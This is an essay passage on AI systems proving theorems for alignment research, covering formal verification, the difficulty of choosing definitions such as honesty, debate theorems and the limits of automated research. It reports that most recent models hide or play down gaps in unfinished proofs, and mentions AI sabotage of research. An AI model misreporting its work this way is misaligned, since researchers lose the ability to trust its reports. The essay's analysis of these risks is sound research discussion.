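AI systems now prove major theorems quickly, which should help theorists more than experimenters. Irving argues that this is because a computer can check a proof, so AI systems can practise proving things without a human judge. Resolution cites AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and hopes to use proofs to separate promising automated research from work that only looks good.

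A proof is grounds for trust only if it has been checked. According to *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, most recent models hide or play down the gaps when they can't finish a proof, so researchers should insist on formal verification. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) explains that people then need to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. This can be much less than the full proof, as it was in the proofs about Signal's software.

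Proofs that take little effort may also impress people less. If experts spent years proving a theorem, they at least thought it was worth the effort. If AI can produce a thousand theorems about alignment in a week, outsiders will learn little from hearing that one of them is true. They will need to know whether its assumptions describe real AI systems.

Choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, in Resolution's view, and research on debate still lacks some that it needs. The existing theorems concern correct answers, and the Alignment Project points out that they guarantee nothing about a debate's outcome when a question has no perfect answer. A theorem about honesty might at least ensure that the system gives its best guess, but researchers are still looking for a mathematical definition of honesty. They also need a better account of when two pieces of evidence are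 independent. A proof checker might have caught the error in the first version of the prover–estimator theorem, but it could not have shown whether real arguments are stable in the way the theorem requires.

AI may learn to choose definitions as well. Resolution argues that anyone who expects AI to match human abilities in general must expect it to acquire this judgement, although it accepts that current systems fall short of the best researchers. Irving expects AI to acquire hard-to-check skills less than a few years after checkable ones, and thinks good definitions may be fairly easy to find because so few people have looked. Chen's agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. Making proofs easier to produce would also help, because an AI system could work out the consequences of twenty possible definitions of honesty, and a researcher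 could discard the definitions with absurd consequences.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that AI can prove theorems. Chen's agents were guided by a score, and no comparable score exists for definitions. The TASTE results suggest that models are still poor at judging research without a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. For example, an AI that adopted a slightly wrong definition of honesty could prove hundreds of theorems about it, and all of them would pass the proof checker. Resolution plans to combine proofs with experiments partly because its theorems will describe simplified models, so even formally proved results will still need some testing.
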